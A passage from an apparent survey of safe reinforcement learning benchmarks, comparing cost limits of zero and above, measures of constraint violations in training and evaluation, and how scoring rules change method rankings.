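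On Walker Pathway, the cost limit is slack, so a constrained method should behave much like its reward-only counterpart. PPO-Lag did, with a reward of 8,974 against PPO's 8,262, but CRPO earned only 1,147. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not, so on this task it should have spent its time improving reward. One possible explanation is that CRAX's methods apply the limit per step, as 25 divided by the episode length. An episode ends early if the walker falls, and the fall itself adds cost. A walker that falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 7 is far below 25 per episode, but its cost per step is 0.07, more than five times the 0.0125 allowed. If this happened, CRPO was trained under a much stricter limit than the one used to score it.

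### What an agent does with its allowance

When the limit does bind, agents tend to use all of it. On Point Goal at level 1, five constrained methods finished with a cost within 0.2 of 25. They should do this, because if a little more cost brings a little more reward, the best policy under the limit uses all of it. The Lagrangian method's penalty weight keeps falling until the agent's cost reaches the limit.

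A benchmark that ranks safe methods by reward thus gives no credit for being safer than required. SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of SAC, finished Point Goal with a cost of 5.4, about a fifth of PPO-Lag's 24.9, but it ranks lower because PPO-Lag earned more reward. Tomilin and colleagues describe some cautious policies on the hardest levels as underusing the available safety budget. That description makes sense if the cost is battery charge, because unused charge is wasted, but it makes less sense if the cost is contact with people.

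Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 to see how the limit affects reward. PPO-Lag adapted to each limit in every environment. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased reward.

Some asymmetry of this kind follows from the mathematics. Let V(d) be the highest expected return possible under limit d. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each episode and follows the best policy for a limit of 15 on heads and the best policy for 35 on tails. Its average cost is at most 25, and its average return is halfway between the two. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well, so

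$$V(25)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\bigl[V(15)+V(35)\bigr],\qquad\text{hence}\qquad V(25)-V(15)\;\ge\;V(35)-V(25).$$

The first units of allowed cost add the most reward, and each further unit adds no more than the one before. Lowering the limit therefore sacrifices the most reward per unit of cost near zero, where a safety engineer would most like to be.

In the HASARD suite, Tomilin and colleagues ran the same kind of test, also with PPO-Lag, using one limit above and one below the default for each task. The agent again kept to each limit and earned less under tighter ones. Both tests show that PPO-Lag responds to the limit, but neither varied the limit for competing methods, so they don't show whether a different limit would change which method comes first.

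### The case for zero

In *SB-TRPO* (December 2025, since revised), Wagner and colleagues argue that no cost is acceptable when any cost means a catastrophe. They also argue that a positive limit such as 25 confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Ray and colleagues' own terminology supports them, since they called the limit, d, a hyperparameter, the usual word for a setting that researchers tune to make training work.

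Their alternative is to require that the agent never visits an unsafe state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit d on average cost is equivalent to this hard constraint only when d = 0. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if the chance of incurring any cost is zero.

Standard methods can run with a cost limit of zero, but they lose a mechanism they depend on. The Lagrangian method lowers its penalty weight only when cost is below the limit. Cost can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the weight can never fall. If the weight grows too slowly, the agent stays unsafe, and if it grows too large, the method can't lower it again.

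CPO has a different problem with a limit of zero. It can spend much of its training in its recovery mode, where it ignores reward and only reduces cost. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a decision problem with two main states. To earn reward, the agent has to move from the first state to the second, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The ideal policy moves to the second state and chooses the safe action. But an untrained agent sometimes chooses the risky action there, so entering the second state less often also lowers its cost. CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to enter that state than it was at the start. If it entered half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half the best possible return.

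SB-TRPO changes how much of each update goes to reducing cost. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy within the permitted distance δ of the current policy $\pi_k$. The next policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr),\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta .$$

The setting β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the achievable cost reduction that the update must deliver. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest cost the update could reach is 36, then β = 0.75 means it must lower the cost to 37, and it can improve reward as long as it meets that requirement. At β = 1 the method behaves essentially like CPO. Wagner and colleagues proved that, in a finite decision problem with β strictly between 0 and 1, the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward available at that cost.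 The working algorithm approximates the exact update by computing one step that would most improve reward and another that would most reduce cost, then blending them with just enough weight on cost to meet the requirement.

### SB-TRPO against methods built for positive limits

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on five level 2 navigation tasks and two speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Training used 20 million steps per run and five seeds, and the existing methods ran with a cost limit of zero. The main measures were the share of episodes without any violation and the safe reward, which is the average return with every episode that had a violation counted as zero.

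On Car Circle, SB-TRPO kept 99% of episodes free of violations and earned a safe reward of 7.5, while CPO was equally safe but earned 0.96. Results were more mixed on the Goal tasks, which have scattered hazards and vases. SB-TRPO completed 68% of Point Goal episodes without a violation. CPO completed 86%, but its safe reward was −1.3 because the reward in this task falls when the robot moves away from the goal. Other methods failed on safety instead. CUP, which takes a step to improve reward and then projects it back towards safe policies, finished with an average cost of 110 after training with a limit of zero.

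SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, which would pass a test with the usual limit of 25, yet the method violated the requirement it was designed for in almost a third of episodes. No method kept more than 89% of episodes free of violations on either Goal task. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying such a policy.

They also retrained four of the existing methods with a limit of 15. RCPO is an early Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO is a relative of CPO that reshapes the region of permitted updates to contain only safe policies. The table gives the safe reward, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

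| Method | Limit in training | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity, violation-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | none | 7.5 (99%) | 1.6 (68%) | 98% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0 | 11 (81%) | 0.09 (79%) | 33% |
| TRPO-Lag | 15 | 6.8 (44%) | −0.18 (82%) | 0% |
| RCPO | 0 | 10 (90%) | −0.01 (85%) | 67% |
| RCPO | 15 | 9.4 (61%) | 1.0 (71%) | 0% |
| CPO | 0 | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (86%) | 99% |
| CPO | 15 | 8.3 (54%) | 0.29 (69%) | 0.1% |
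| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.54 (97%) | −2.2 (88%) | 97% |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 11 (69%) | 1.2 (66%) | 0.9% |

The Swimmer column is the best evidence for their position. With a cost limit of zero, CPO's robot stayed under the speed limit throughout 99% of episodes. With a cost limit of 15, it broke the speed limit in nearly all of them. That cost limit allows an average of 15 violations per episode, whether they are spread over every episode or concentrated in a few.

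Results on the other two tasks support the claim that the choice of limit can change which method looks best, although CRAX's tests could not settle this. With a limit of zero, the four existing methods rank by safe reward, from best to worst, as TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and C-TRPO on both Car Circle and Point Goal. With a limit of 15, TRPO-Lag and C-TRPO swap places on both tasks. In all four cases, the gap between these two methods is more than twice either method's standard deviation across runs.

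The same numbers weaken part of the case for SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easy tasks such as Car Circle, the looser limit made methods less safe without substantially improving reward. That is true of the two Lagrangian methods, but CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, even though every episode with a violation counted as zero. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO on both measures, so some of SB-TRPO's lead on that task comes from running the other methods at a limit where they work badly. SB-TRPO's safety advantage on Car Circle is real, because none of the other four methods came near 99% safety with a limit of 15.

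SB-TRPO also has a tuning parameter, β. When Wagner and colleagues varied it between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave safer policies with less reward, in a nearly linear relationship, so anyone using the method still has to choose a trade-off. But changing β doesn't change the requirement of zero cost against which the results are judged. Wagner and colleagues objected to d = 25 because it changes that requirement.

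### Warning the agent before it does harm

A limit of zero is especially hard to combine with an indicator cost, which is 0 until something goes wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty as a paradox. The agent learns about danger only from violations, so if it stopped violating the constraint, it would gradually lose what it had learned. They conclude that methods that learn this way can't settle at zero violations.

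Their method, the safe set actor-critic, replaces the indicator with a safety index that rises before a collision. For an obstacle at distance x, it is

$$\phi=\sigma+x_{\min}^{\,n}-x^{\,n}-k\,\dot x ,$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance, $\dot x$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are positive settings. Take n = 1, k = 0.5, a safe distance of 0.3 metres and a negligible σ. A robot standing still half a metre from an obstacle has an index of −0.2, which is safe. If it is approaching at one metre per second from the same spot, the index is 0.3. The agent has touched nothing, but the index already marks its state as dangerous.

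The constraint applies to each action. If the index is well above zero, the action must lower it by a set amount. If the index is already low, the action must not push it above zero. The method learns to predict how each action will change the index. A second neural network sets a penalty weight for each state instead of one for the whole task.

Ma and colleagues tested the safe set actor-critic with Safety Gym's Point robot in four layouts of hazards and pillars, using five seeds. It had a few violations early in training and none once it had converged. CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, all with a cost limit of zero, continued to commit a small number of violations until the end of training. The safe set actor-critic also earned less reward than these three methods, which Ma and colleagues attributed partly to the others driving straight across hazards.

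This is a cleaner result than SB-TRPO's, but the agent had more help. Someone wrote a formula in advance that defines danger, and the agent had to observe both the distance to each obstacle and how fast that distance was changing. The guarantee also assumes that some action can always lower the index. An ordinary Safety Gym cost provides none of this. Wagner and colleagues used the ordinary cost, and no method came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. They name the cost's sparseness as one reason, since the agent gets the same signal whether it narrowly misses an obstacle or stays far away from it.

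The HASARD suite builds another kind of hard constraint into the rules of the game. In its Volcanic Venture task, the agent jumps between platforms above lava. In the normal version, the agent loses one point of health for each time step on the lava, and the better methods lose about 50 points per episode, close to the limit. In the hard version, the first touch removes all remaining health and ends the episode. In the hard version of Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons back to a base, exceeding the agent's carrying capacity immediately adds a cost of 10. Ending the episode also removes all the reward the agent could still have earned, so even an agent that ignores cost has a reason to be careful. A good score in the hard version of Volcanic Venture may therefore come more from the game's rules than from the safety method.

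### Why keep a limit above zero?

A positive limit makes sense for some costs. Wagner and colleagues themselves accept one for wear and for resources, giving the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. A limit of zero battery use would forbid the mission. The limit also has a natural value here, set by the battery's capacity.

A more general worry is that agents given a limit of zero often stay safe by not doing the task. In videos from the SB-TRPO experiments, CPO and C-TRPO drove back and forth near the centre of Car Circle instead of going round it, kept away from the part of Car Goal where the goals and hazards were, and sometimes made the swimmer go backwards. C-TRPO's one-legged Hopper always stayed within its speed limit but earned a reward of only 4.2, against 860 for SB-TRPO.

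A limit of zero doesn't fully explain why agents give up. CPO also had a limit of zero on the same Hopper task, and it earned a reward of 880 without any violations. Agents also give up under positive limits when the task is hard enough. At the top level of CRAX's Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground, PPO-Lag had a limit of 25 and finished with a cost of 1.4 and a reward of zero. An agent seems likely to give up whenever stopping is much easier to learn than doing the task safely, and a limit of zero makes this more common.

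In some settings, zero cost is also unattainable. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a simulated left turn at a busy junction, and the agent still incurred a cost in about 0.5% of steps. They found that other cars occasionally drove into the agent's car after it had stopped. When the agent can't meet a constraint, the penalty weight in a Lagrangian method grows without limit, even though no policy could prevent the events being penalized.

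A limit of zero is also hard to verify. If a policy completes n test episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy in CRAX on 128 episodes, so even a policy with no violations in testing could have a true rate of about 2%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 episodes without a violation. An average cost of 25 is much easier to check, which may be part of its appeal to people who run benchmarks.

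### Matching the limit to the application

A positive limit suits battery use, joint wear and brief overheating within a manufacturer's tolerance, provided that the limit is based on what the equipment can withstand. A limit of zero suits control of a nuclear reactor, which Tomilin and colleagues give as an example in both of their suites. It also suits a robot arm working next to people, at least for forceful contact.

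Driving is used to argue both for and against a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues list it among the cases for zero, since a car must never break speed or distance limits in critical zones. HASARD describes perfect safety in driving as unattainable, because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect, and aims to minimise unsafe behaviour instead. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different costs. A limit of zero on speeding is reasonable because a car controls its own speed, but a limit on collisions has to allow for some that no driver could avoid, such as when someone steps out in front of the car. That allowance should come from accident data, and it would be far below one time step in 40.

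## Which violations do the reported numbers count?

A constrained agent has usually completed thousands of training episodes before a researcher tests it. A benchmark can count the unsafe steps in all of those episodes or only in a final test. It can also check either the average number of unsafe steps per episode or each episode's total against the safety limit. The same agent can pass under one method and fail under another, and benchmark builders have not agreed on which to use.

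### Counting everything that happens in training

Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym with learning in the real world in mind. They expected simulators to fall short wherever AI systems deal with people, so robots would have to learn on the job, and a robot that learns by trial and error can hurt someone long before its training ends. They recommended three measurements. Two describe the final policy, the agent's behaviour at the end of training: its return and its cost. The third is the cost rate, which covers the whole run. For a run of N time steps it is

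$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}c_t .$$

Ray et al. called their choice of the cost rate $\rho_c$, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps $N$, potentially controversial and gave several reasons for it. When each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0, a lower rate means that a smaller share of steps were unsafe. Unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It includes the unsafe steps that the limit permits, because Ray et al. assumed that equal sums of cost carry about equal risk. The rate is also easy to compare with $d$, the limit on cost per episode. If episodes last $T_{ep}$ steps on average, the average cost of a training episode was within the limit exactly when $\rho_c T_{ep}\le d$. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the threshold is a cost rate of 0.025.

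That threshold still allows a lot of harm. A run of 10 million steps, the length used for Point and Car, contains 10,000 episodes, so a run that exactly meets the limit on average contains 250,000 unsafe steps. If each of those steps were a collision with a person, this training would be unacceptable outside a simulator. A Doggo run is ten times as long, so it could contain 2.5 million unsafe steps.

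The cost rate did add information in the original benchmark. Averaged over the 18 environments with costs, PPO-Lag's final policies exceeded the cost limit by less than 3% of the amount that reward-only PPO's did. But PPO-Lag's cost rate over the whole run was about 25% of PPO's, and CPO's was 65%. The final cost alone would leave out the considerable unsafe behaviour of PPO-Lag's agents during training.

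Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the cost rate. First, a very long run can make a bad start look small. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode after that. Its cost rate falls from 0.019 after 10 million steps to 0.011 after 100 million, although the later steps undo none of the early harm. Second, the cost rate doesn't show instability. An agent that alternates between equally long phases with costs of 50 and 0 per episode has the same rate as one that stays at 25. Ray and colleagues considered the alternating run clearly worse, but judged the cost rate a good measure on balance.

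### How the final policy took over

Gronauer placed safe exploration outside the scope of Bullet-Safety-Gym in 2022. He reasoned that many robots learn first in simulation, where failure harms nobody and can even help the agent learn, so safety matters once the policy moves to a real machine. He also switched off exploration noise, the random variation that makes an agent try new actions, before measuring the final policy. His scores therefore leave out violations that happened during training and any that the noise would have caused during evaluation.

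This argument works well when a robot stops learning before it leaves the simulator, but it doesn't cover a robot that keeps learning afterwards or one whose simulator didn't match the real world. Ji and colleagues warn that results from Safety-Gymnasium may transfer only to a limited extent to complex safety-critical applications.

Their main tables nevertheless follow the same practice, reporting return and cost from evaluation episodes but not the cost rate. A bar chart shows how often each method's training costs fell into each band, from strongly unsafe to strongly safe. PPO-Lag was in both extreme bands more often than CPO, which stayed closer to the limit. The chart therefore shows instability that a cost rate misses, but it doesn't show the total harm done in training.

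Some researchers kept reporting the older measure, cost rate. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) used it to evaluate Simmer, a method that starts training with a strict cost limit and then relaxes it. On six Safety Gym tasks, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Simmer earned returns similar to those of the same Lagrangian method without the schedule, but its cost rate was generally lower. Comparing only final returns would have missed most of this benefit.

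Part of the improvement follows from the schedule itself. An agent that spent a quarter of its training at each limit, and exactly met all four, would average a cost of 17.5 per episode, 30% less than an agent held to 25 throughout. Sootla and colleagues also found that stricter starting limits usually led to a smaller initial burst of cost. No schedule removed the burst, which they consider inevitable for a method with no prior knowledge of its environment. Eckel and colleagues still used the cost rate in 2024, alongside their measure of how long violations last.

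The headline numbers in CRAX (2026) are again for final performance. Tomilin and colleagues test each policy after 500 million steps. Each time step in Humanoid lasts 0.015 seconds, so a run of that length would take 87 days on a real robot. Training this long belongs in a simulator, which supports Gronauer's position. But Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training and reported them in an appendix.

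### What the final policy leaves out

The measure in the CRAX appendix is called cumulative violation. Let $\hat C(t)$ be the average episode cost of the policy when evaluated after t training steps, and let training run from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Then

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\bigr)\,dt .$$

This metric is the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. A value of 0.5 means the average overshoot was half the limit. Periods below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset periods above it.

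The table compares the measures for three invented runs of 10 million steps, with a limit of 25 and an indicator cost. The evaluations are assumed to match the training episodes.

| Cost per episode during training | Unsafe steps | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 25 |
| Equal phases at 0 and 50 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 or 50 |
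| 100 for the first tenth, then 10 | 190,000 | 0.019 | 0.3 | 10 |

Cumulative violation distinguishes the swinging run from the steady one, which the cost rate fails to do. But it gives the steady run a perfect score despite its 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues had rejected measures that count only cost above the limit, arguing that cost within the limit also carries risk. The swinging run's final cost depends entirely on when training stops.

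CRAX's measure also comes from evaluating the policy at points during training. Ray and colleagues wanted to count the cost of the episodes in which the agent was learning, which may be different.

Tomilin and colleagues plotted cumulative violation at the first difficulty level for four methods: PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS. PPO-PID is a variant of PPO-Lag whose penalty weight also responds to how fast the cost is changing. P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit. FOCOPS bounds the expected cost of each update while keeping the new policy close to the old one.

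On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four methods met the cost limit at the end of training. Three of them had exceeded it earlier, but the final scores don't count those violations. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned the task, so its result is weak evidence about safe learning. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Its training run was long enough for 250,000 full-length episodes, so if those episodes incurred as much cost as its evaluation episodes, it accumulated more than 6 million units of cost above the limit.

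P3O also won the most combinations of task and level in CRAX's main results, 8 of 24. On average it learned faster than the other three methods, but it had the highest cumulative violation on nearly every task. A researcher could reasonably pick P3O for training in simulation, but its high cumulative violation is a reason for caution when training on a physical robot.

The difference between PPO-Lag and PPO-PID is also clearer during training. The two finished close together, but PPO-PID overshot less on every task where either overshot.

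### Different episodes, same average

Benchmarks usually average cost over episodes, whether they count training or only the final policy. The average doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. For example, one policy might have a cost of 20 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both pass a limit of 25.

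Two measures distinguish them. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. The excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed the limit, counting zero for episodes that stay within it. The next table adds two more invented policies and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Cost per episode | Average | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average of worst 10% |
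|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 0 in nine episodes, 200 in the tenth | 20 | 10% | 17.5 | 200 |
| 0 in half, 40 in half | 20 | 50% | 7.5 | 40 |
| Always 26 | 26 | 100% | 1 | 26 |

The first three policies pass the usual test, but the fourth fails even though it never exceeds the limit by more than 1. For most hazards, an engineer would prefer the fourth policy to the second.

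A limit on average cost can encourage such uneven behaviour. If a unit of cost brings more reward in some episodes than in others, the best policy under the limit concentrates its unsafe steps in the episodes where they bring the most reward. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, produced this effect with a simulated double pendulum task designed so that reducing cost also hurt performance. CPO and TRPO-Lag learned policies that favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Both met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely, and some episodes resembled those of an agent trained with no limit.

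Moderate variation between episodes also matters, because constrained agents tend to incur as much cost as the limit allows. If a policy's average cost equals a limit of 25 and its episode costs are spread symmetrically around that average, about half of its episodes exceed the limit. The methods that finished CRAX's Point Goal task almost exactly at the limit probably exceeded it in many episodes, but their averages don't show how many.

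Averaging over tasks can also hide costs above the limit on individual tasks. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained methods kept their average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. For TRPO-Lag, this is true only of the average over the six tasks, which was 0.98 times the limit. On Humanoid, its cost was 2.38 times the limit, or about 60 per episode.

### How often and by how much

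The violation rate and the excess cost can give conflicting results. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which tests agents that adapt to a new task without further training. The agent's neural network stays fixed, but it receives the record of the agent's earlier episodes, so its behaviour can improve as the record grows. In two of the five environments, a simulated robot has to discover a hidden speed limit. In the other three, the goal and the obstacles are hidden.

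Each test consisted of 10 to 50 episodes on one unfamiliar task, with a randomly drawn cost limit. Because the limit varied between tests, average cost was hard to interpret. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode under limits of 5 and 45 has an average cost below the average limit of 25, yet it exceeds the limit of 5 every time. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier work on such agents had evaluated safety by average cost.

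The table gives results for three methods on the two speed-limit tasks. Safe AD learns to imitate recorded learning histories. A-Lag adds a penalty on actions it predicts will be costly, and adjusts the penalty after each test episode. CDT, an older method, chooses actions to match a target return and a target cost.

| Task and method | Violation rate | Average overshoot per violation | Excess cost |
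|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, CDT | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, CDT | 23.9% | 85 | 20.2 |

The excess cost is the violation rate times the average overshoot per violation:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,C-d)\bigr]=\Pr(C>d)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[C-d\mid C>d\bigr],$$

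where C is the cost of an episode. With Ant, A-Lag broke the limit about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so their excess costs were nearly equal. With HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower average cost and the lower excess cost, yet it broke the limit more often.

These differences are modest, and the study used three seeds per method. The comparison with CDT is much clearer. With Ant, CDT and Safe AD exceeded the limit almost equally often, but CDT's excess cost was about 18 times as high. In a benchmark that reported only the violation rate, the two methods would have looked about equally safe.

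A-Lag's adjustable penalty also had opposite effects on the two measures. With Ant, switching it on made violations rarer but larger, lowering the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% and raising the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

Which measure matters more depends on the limit. If the limit is a battery's capacity, any overshoot ends the mission, so the violation rate is the natural choice. If it is a recommended dose of radiation, the size of the overshoot also matters. When the limit is zero, the excess cost is the average cost, and the violation rate is the share of episodes with any unsafe step, which Wagner and colleagues used in arguing for a limit of zero.

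Kwon and colleagues counted every test episode, including the early ones in which the agent was still searching for the goal or the speed limit, so their evaluation is closer to a test of safe exploration than a test of a finished policy is. It doesn't count the cost the teacher incurred while producing the training data.

### Constraints on the worst episodes

Researchers can also design the constraint itself to account for bad episodes. One option is to limit a percentile of the cost, known in finance as value at risk. The 90% value at risk is the lowest cost that at least 90% of episodes do not exceed. For the policy with a cost of 200 in every tenth episode, it is 0, because the other nine episodes have no cost. A limit on value at risk therefore fails to rule out this policy, and would still fail if the cost in every tenth episode were 2,000.

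Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this by averaging the worst episodes. At level α, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\;\Bigl\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

and with α = 0.9 it is the average of the worst 10%. For the same policy it is 200, far over a limit of 25. A policy that passes can still have an occasional episode above the limit, provided that the other bad episodes are mild enough.

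Costs in the worst 1% of episodes are hard to estimate because 100 episodes include only one such episode, and the policy changes with every update, so old episodes soon stop describing the current agent. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its algorithm divides each episode's cost by the limit, caps the result at 1, and compares recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer chooses in advance. This distribution specifies how many episodes may have zero cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the costs in between should be spread. The algorithm uses the mismatch to compute an upper bound on risk. It trains the agent to earn more reward while the bound is low enough, and ignores reward to reduce cost when the bound is too high.

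With a limit of 25, the cap converts episode costs of 26 and 200 to the same value, 1, so SteinGate's risk bound reflects how often the agent exceeds the limit but not by how much. Chemingui and colleagues chose this deliberately, treating every breach as equally catastrophic. This suits accidents that cause total loss whenever they happen, but not hazards whose harm keeps growing past the limit.

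In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that can favour uneven costs. They argue that a cost budget suits fuel or total exposure, but not limits such as the force on a walking robot's joints, where staying under the limit now doesn't make it acceptable to exceed it later. In their method, each violation reduces the chance that the agent goes on collecting reward. In a simplified version that treats each episode as a whole, the agent survives an episode of total cost C with probability $e^{-\lambda C}$. If λ = 0.05, a policy that always costs 20 survives 37% of the time. A policy that costs 200 in every tenth episode and nothing in the others has the same average cost but survives 90% of the time, and raising the 200 to 2,000 would barely change that survival rate. Milosevic and colleagues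 proved that a single survival figure of this kind doesn't set a general upper limit on total cost.

### A limit on every episode

The strictest of these requirements is that every episode stays within the limit. Unlike a limit of zero, this still permits some cost, but good episodes cannot offset a bad one. Of the four invented policies above, only the one whose cost is always 20 meets this requirement.

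Sootla and colleagues enforce this by showing the agent how much of its allowance remains. The remaining share starts at $z_0=1$, and each cost reduces it:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}.$$

Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of its normal reward. With an infinite penalty, the best policy provably stays within the limit with probability one, as long as some policy can. Because the method changes only the environment, it works with almost any learning algorithm.

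The agent needs to observe z because the right action can depend on how much cost it has already accumulated. Suppose two routes through a hazard cross at one point. The first adds 20 to the total cost before the crossing and 5 after it, while the second adds 5 before and 20 after. Either route meets a limit of 25, but an agent that starts on the first and switches to the second accumulates 40. At the crossing, the agent's route can't be determined from its position. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the double-pendulum task, the agent became overcautious, stayed well below the cost limit and performed worse.

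In the inventors' tests on a simple pendulum task, their method stayed within the limit in every episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. In a Safety Gym environment, their method still exceeded the limit in a few episodes, and CPO and TRPO-Lag did so regularly. The Safety Gym comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the limit was set at the average cost of an agent trained on reward alone, so methods that limit average cost had almost nothing to correct. A practical agent also needs a finite penalty. In the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the limit, but values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, which the inventors attribute to numerical problems.

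Chemingui and colleagues later tested Sauté, Simmer and SteinGate on standard Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They also tested CPO, which limits the average cost, and EVO, which fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs. Each cell gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Method | Point Goal | Car Goal | Point Circle |
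|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% (19.2) | 26% (22.9) | 78% (47.2) |
| Sauté | 56% (14.3) | 58% (17.5) | 99% (41.3) |
| Simmer | 86% (12.3) | 70% (15.6) | 92% (40.8) |
| EVO | 99% (3.7) | 100% (3.2) | 99% (44.3) |
| SteinGate | 99% (9.8) | 100% (12.7) | 99% (46.2) |

Sauté is designed to keep every episode within the limit, but it broke the limit in more than 40% of episodes on both Goal tasks. Part of the gap between this result and the original may come from which episodes each group counted. Sootla and colleagues tested saved policies in a simpler layout, whereas this table covers episodes from training.

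CPO's low shares of compliant episodes are also weaker evidence against average limits than they appear. Chemingui and colleagues describe its violations on Car Goal as frequent and sustained, so CPO seems to have exceeded even the average limit there. Its high returns come only from the minority of episodes that complied.

SteinGate's result is strong, but part of its compliance may come from aiming lower than CPO, which was allowed to reach the limit of 25. Excluding episodes at zero or at the limit, SteinGate's default reference distribution has an average of two sevenths of the limit, or about 7. With a reference whose average was even lower, the agent earned less reward, as expected.

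The table also leaves out the first 8 million of the 10 million training steps, which appear only as curves of average cost. Requiring the limit to hold in every episode doesn't by itself make those steps safe. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté doesn't address violations during training, so a robot could stay within the limit in every episode after training and still have exceeded it thousands of times while learning.

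Researchers who publish the cost and length of every training and test episode don't have to choose between most of these measures in advance, because readers can compute the cost rate, violation rate, excess cost and average cost of the worst episodes from the data.

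## How do scoring rules change which method comes first?

A safe reinforcement learning result contains at least two numbers, reward and cost, and a ranking has to turn them into a single order. Several benchmark papers report enough detail to rank the same results under a different rule, and doing so often changes which method comes first.

### Safety Gym's rules

Ray and colleagues proposed two rules for comparing agents in one environment. An agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that keeps it, however high its return. Among agents that keep the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, agent A dominates agent B if

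$$J_r(A)\ge J_r(B)\quad\text{and}\quad \rho_c(A)\le \rho_c(B),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Here $\rho_c$ is the cost rate over the whole of training. The rules leave some pairs unranked: if one safe agent earns more and another had the lower cost rate, neither dominates. They also don't separate an agent with a cost of 26 per episode from one with a cost of 260.

Returns differ in size from task to task, so Ray and colleagues needed common units before they could average. They divided each result by that of PPO trained on reward alone in the same environment:

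$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

The middle quantity is the violation, which is 0 for a run within the limit and 1 for a run that exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. These are averages over all 18 environments with costs, with three seeds in each. TRPO, like PPO, is a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

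| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
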